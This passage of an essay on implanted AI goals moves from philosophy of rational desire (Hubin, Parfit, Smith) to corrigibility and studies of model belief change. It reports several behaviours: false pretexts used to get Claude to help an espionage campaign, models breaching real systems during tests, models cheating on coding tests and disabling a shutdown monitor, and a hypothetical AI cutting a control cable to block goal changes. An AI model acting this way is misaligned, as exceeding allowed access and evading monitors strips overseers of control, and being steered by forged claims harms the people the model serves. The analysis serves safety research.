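Ten years before Parfit's paper, Hubin replied to an earlier version of the argument, in which Parfit called it arbitrary to treat Tuesdays differently. Hubin answers that a preference can be arbitrary only from some point of view. For example, there may be no moral reason to prefer that a pain be yours rather than mine, but the difference matters a great deal from the point of view of my own interests. To show that the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays is irrational, Parfit would have to show that reason requires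 everybody to adopt some point of view from which the attitude is arbitrary. The man can't give a reason for his attitude, but Hubin thinks nobody can give a reason for any final desire, including the desire to avoid pain.

Richard Norman argued in *Reasons for Actions* (1971) that wanting a saucer of mud for no further purpose is unintelligible and cannot give anyone a reason to act. The same might be said of an implanted goal, which can seem just as odd. Hubin replies that we fail to understand the person, not the desire. We wonder how she came to want such a thing, but an answer would give us the desire's cause and not a justification for it. In the greenhouse case, an engineer could show us the edit that caused the AI's goal, but this would not tell us whether the AI has a reason to cool.

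Hubin's strongest point is that, for any set of desires, one can easily construct a standard that condemns it. Someone who criticises the AI's final goal has to explain why the AI should accept their standard, and an appeal to what most people want is not enough. Parfit's strongest answer is that Hubin has to treat a preference for agony on Tuesdays as no less rational than the ordinary wish to avoid agony on any day. On Hubin's view, Parfit argues, every reason ultimately comes from desires that people have no reason to have. That is hard to accept about agony but much easier to accept about the temperature of an empty greenhouse, so Parfit's case is far more convincing against a cruel implanted goal than against a pointless one.

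Hubin adds in a note that even if some things really are worth wanting and others aren't, a final desire for something worthless should perhaps be called "mistaken" rather than "irrational". A belief can be false even if the believer has reasoned perfectly, and a desire might be mistaken in the same way. He admits that this may be only a dispute over words. The distinction seems useful for an implanted goal, because the fault would lie in what the AI wants and not in how it reasons.

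To find a final goal mistaken in this sense, an AI would need to correct a belief about value, such as the belief that a cool greenhouse is worth having for its own sake. This would not fall under Hume's exception, because the AI could already know every relevant fact about orchids, coolers and electricity. Parfit treats such beliefs differently from the smoker's. He thinks a desire that depends on a belief about what is worth wanting is rational only if that belief is rational. Correcting the belief would therefore count as criticism of the goal, but the AI could not correct it by running trials on orchids.

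### Whether reason requires any goals

Some philosophers think that reason requires every rational agent to want certain things. If so, even an AI with a single implanted goal might fail to want something it ought to want. Smith distinguishes two versions of this idea. He illustrates both with a requirement to help other people get what they want, though he doesn't claim that this requirement exists.

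Suppose a gardener is cold and wants Greenhouse 7 to be warmer. The AI knows this and knows it could help by turning off the coolers. A "belief-rationalist" holds that in a fully rational agent these two beliefs would produce a desire to turn the coolers off, without any prior desire to help. A "desire-rationalist" holds that beliefs alone can't produce this desire, but that every fully rational agent already wants to help others get what they want. The AI would then reach the new desire by ordinary reasoning about how to help.

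If the desire-rationalist is right, a fully rational AI would always have a desire from which to begin correcting itself. But an edit could remove that desire, leaving the AI less than fully rational, and the fact that rationality requires the desire would not restore it. If the belief-rationalist is right, the AI might need only the two beliefs, as long as the edit had not also damaged its ability to respond to them. In either case, the AI would gain a reason to turn off the coolers but might still want the greenhouse cool. The new desire could outweigh the implanted goal without showing that anything was wrong with it.

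In the paper, Smith aims to clarify this debate, and he leaves open whether there are any such requirements. He also sees little reason to prefer either version. Someone who realises he is standing on another person's gouty toe wants to move his foot, but ordinary talk doesn't settle whether the realisation alone produced this desire or whether he already wanted to avoid hurting people.

An AI might also be unable to respond to a requirement that applies to it. According to Smith, Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberating could lead them to want to do it. By that standard, an AI whose only final goal was a cool greenhouse would have no reason to give up the goal if deliberating could not lead it to want to. Smith is unsure whether those who think reason requires certain desires should accept Williams's condition. Without that condition, the gardener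 could be right that the AI has good reason to turn off the coolers, even if nothing she said would persuade it.

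## The risk that false evidence ends a good goal

Suppose the orchids in Greenhouse 7 do die above 20°C, and a rival nursery wants them dead. The rival sends the AI a forged report that two plants survived a month at 23°C. If the AI trusts the report, its probability that the orchids are delicate falls from 0.9 to about 0.083, just as it did when the surviving plants were real. It turns the coolers off and the orchids die, even though it reasoned as well as before.

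A belief-dependent goal lapses when the AI rejects the supporting belief, whether or not the belief is false and whether or not the goal is bad. (Recovery from activation steering is probably just as indiscriminate, since a model that returns to its topic would resist helpful steering too.)

### Deception and convenient falsehoods

A good goal can also rest on a falsehood. Suppose an engineer wants Greenhouse 7 cool because the gardeners there keep fainting in the heat. The AI cares about plants but not about gardeners, so the engineer trains it on documents that describe the orchids as delicate. When the AI discovers that the orchids are hardy, it turns the coolers off and the gardeners start fainting again, so correcting a real error has made the outcome worse.

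Something similar could happen to a language model. Hu and colleagues' documents against reward hacking claimed that following users' intentions is the most efficient way to get reward. A model that followed users' intentions only for this reason would have a reason to stop once it found a task where cheating got more reward.

Attackers already use false claims to remove an AI's restraints. Anthropic reports that people who used Claude in an espionage campaign told it they had it working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, helping to test defences. They also split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks, so Claude might have helped even without the lie.

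A false belief can have this effect even if nobody intends to deceive the AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. If a model's restraint applies only to real computers, believing that the targets are simulated removes that restraint. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) adds that the three models differed in how they behaved once there was evidence that the targets were real, so learning the truth may not restore the restraint in every model.

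An AI can protect itself by allowing for forgery, but this also makes it discount honest reports. In the earlier calculation, the greenhouse AI needed evidence of more than 81 to 1 before it would stop cooling, and two surviving plants gave it 100 to 1. Suppose it now thinks that, if the orchids were delicate and the trial went badly, there would be a 2% chance of somebody sending it a forged report of success. A report of two survivors then favours "hardy" by only about 34 to 1, so the AI keeps cooling. It would keep cooling even if the forgery risk were only 1 in 400. This caution would defeat the rival's trick, but it would also prevent an honest gardener's report of two survivors from persuading the AI to stop.

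### When dependence is worth the risk

Suppose the greenhouse now holds a new hybrid that the engineers think needs cold. There is a 10% chance that they are wrong and it needs warmth. They can make the AI's goal of cooling depend on the belief that the hybrid needs cold, or make the goal purely final.

If the hybrid needs warmth, cooling it for years causes a loss of 100. An AI with the final goal always makes this mistake, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If an AI with the dependent goal discovers the error 60% of the time, its expected loss is lower by 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6.

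But if the hybrid does need cold, someone may wrongly persuade the AI that it doesn't. Suppose this happens 5% of the time and that the outcome is worse by 80 when the AI loses the goal. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 80 = 3.6, so the dependent goal is better by 2.4. At 10%, the expected loss rises to 7.2 and the final goal is better. The two goals are equally good at about 8.3%.

More generally, let *q* be the probability that the belief is false, *d* the chance that the AI drops it if it is false, and *w* the chance that the AI drops it if it is true. Let *C* be the cost of persisting in an error and *L* the cost of losing a good goal. Dependence is better when:

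*d* / *w* > (1 − *q*) × *L* / (*q* × *C*)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 7.2, so the AI must be more than 7.2 times as likely to give up the belief when it is false as when it is true. The required ratio rises to about 79 if the engineers are 99% sure about the hybrid, and falls to 0.8 if they are only 50% sure. Making a goal depend on a belief is therefore much more attractive when the designers doubt the belief.

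The values of *q*, *C* and *L* are guesses and would differ from goal to goal. Researchers have measured something close to *d* and *w*, but mainly for answers to questions, not for beliefs that support a goal. The 60% for *d* looks optimistic if the AI has only its own reasoning to rely on. The reasoning model in *Believe It or Not* reversed its position on an implanted claim in at most 10% of cases. If *d* is 10%, dependence is worthwhile only if *w* is below about 1.4%.

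### How readily models give up true beliefs

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models for it, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model answered a question, then a scripted user insisted three times on a particular wrong answer. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles.

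On the puzzles, whether a model gave in depended largely on whether it could check what the user said. Yang and colleagues calculated the smallest number of clues needed to refute each wrong answer. The models adopted 6.4% of the answers that a single clue could refute, but 48.0% of those that took 12 or 16 clues. On the difficult puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% if they couldn't. Two of the models were also run with reasoning at its maximum. They solved nearly all the difficult puzzles and never gave in on a reasoning problem, although one ran out of space on some of the largest problems, so those answers were missing.

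A model that gives in on a puzzle it can't solve may never have had a true belief about the answer. But the greenhouse AI could be in much the same position if its developers told it, correctly, that the hybrid needs cold. It couldn't check this by reasoning, and it would have little other knowledge to help it answer a confident visitor who disagreed. The developers could make the belief firmer by training the AI on documents about the hybrid, but if they were wrong, this would also make their mistake harder to correct.

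The scripted users offered no forged evidence, and their wording made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than fallacies or emotional appeals. A skilled deceiver might succeed more often. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader supplied relevant information. However, the persuasion technique had little effect on how much the model's behaviour changed, so a shift in a model's stated beliefs may not lead to a matching shift in its behaviour.

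Other tests produced very different rates. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), Xiao, Tian and colleagues put nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, through three rounds of pressure to change a correct medical answer. The models kept between 1.55% and 92.24% of their correct answers. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% when the user just kept asking it to check, but 96.2% when a simulated chief of medicine disagreed. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their correct judgments when users asserted something false. These rates vary so much that a designer could not estimate *w* without testing the particular model on the particular belief.

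### Whether models can tell correction from deception

A model that never changes its mind would have a low rate of wrong persuasion, so a test also has to measure whether the model accepts good corrections. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both. They asked models multiple-choice questions about knowledge and safety, then argued for three turns, for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. They also retrained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B only to resist misleading arguments, and another to resist them and accept good corrections.

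| Model and questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 85.3% | 51.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 26.3% | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| Llama, safety, before retraining | 71.7% | 94.2% | 0.8 |
| Llama, safety, trained only to resist | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| Llama, safety, trained to do both | 70.3% | 14.0% | 5.0 |

None of these ratios reaches the 7.2 that the hybrid example requires. But the experiment applied the same amount of persuasion to right and wrong answers, which may not happen in practice. If honest people challenged false beliefs five times as often as deceivers challenged true ones, GPT-4o's ratio on the knowledge questions would rise to just over 8. A developer could therefore make dependence safer by controlling who can talk to the AI, even if the AI got no better at judging arguments.

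Training a model to resist pressure often makes it worse at accepting evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four small open models. When a model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without evidence. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. Before any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers on average and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did better overall, abandoning 17.1% and correcting 53.7%. On two of the four question sets, its correction rate was more than 7.2 times its abandonment rate.

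The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure on a set of fact-checking questions. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by about 50 points. Training models to do both at once, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, worked better, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to alter one without the other.

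The models' corrections also depended partly on where the evidence came from. All four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the user presented the reference note as a personal opinion. This could help an AI ignore unreliable people, but a deceiver can imitate a reliable source, as the rival nursery did.

### Building acceptance of changes into the goal

If a goal depends on a belief, it can't be revised until the AI rejects that belief. Developers could instead change the goal directly, if the AI doesn't resist. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes made through channels its developers have designated.

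This is difficult to arrange. If developers forbid an AI to refuse changes, it may stop them from sending any. If they reward it for accepting changes, it may misbehave in order to receive some. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one:

1. Give the AI the option of refusing changes at no cost, so that each action comes in two versions, one that refuses changes and one that accepts them.
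2. For each action, estimate how much total reward the AI would expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused any change and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Reward the AI by that estimate for choosing either version, and add a small bonus if it chooses to accept changes.
4. Make the AI care only about the reward for its present choice, and give it the reward before the action takes effect.

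If *Q*(*a*, refuse) is the estimate for action *a* and *δ* is the bonus, the new reward is *Q*(*a*, refuse) for refusing and *Q*(*a*, refuse) + *δ* for accepting.

Suppose the greenhouse AI has a purely final goal of cooling, and its developers may send a change through a control panel. The AI could cut the panel's cable before running the coolers, but this would take time. The table gives invented values, with a bonus of 1.

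| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the coolers and refuse changes | 90 | 90 |
| Run the coolers and accept changes | 60 | 91 |
| Cut the cable, run the coolers and refuse changes | 85 | 85 |
| Cut the cable, run the coolers and accept changes | 85 | 86 |

Under the original goal, the AI refuses changes, and would cut the cable if it could not refuse. After the transformation, it runs the coolers and accepts changes. The estimates still take the future into account, so the AI plans as well as it did before. But it gains nothing from still having the goal tomorrow, because it cares only about the reward for its present choice.

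Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests a change, the AI performs as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. The proof covers goals that place no value on their own survival. The claim about performance also assumes that an action's effects, other than those on the goal itself, don't depend on which goal the AI has. This assumption could fail if, for example, people treated the AI differently because of its goal.

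In a simple simulated world, an agent had to cross a square that had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. An agent with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, while an ordinary agent accepted it in 6%. An agent that could not refuse shutdown requests disabled the square in 62.5% of runs.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models not to disable the monitor and they may have just followed that instruction. They also had not been trained on the transformed reward. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, which is expected because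 the transformation makes a goal easier to change but doesn't improve the goal itself.

Hudson's transformed goal has other limits. An AI with this goal could do serious damage before anyone requests a change, or block a request by accident. If it could block requests without giving anything up, the goal would give it no reason not to. Extending the goal to cover any AI systems the AI creates would require a list of the actions that would create uncorrigible ones, and Hudson leaves open how to make that list complete.

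The transformation doesn't protect a belief-dependent goal from deception either. If the original goal is to keep the orchids alive, the AI's estimates still depend on what it believes about orchids, so a forged report could make it turn the coolers off. A developer could avoid this by applying the transformation to a purely final goal of keeping the greenhouse cool. But then the developers would have to discover that the orchids were hardy, and they could be deceived too. Hudson warns that someone could also use the channel to replace a beneficial goal with one that serves private interests. If the rival nursery gained access to the control panel, it could change the goal without deceiving the AI about orchids.
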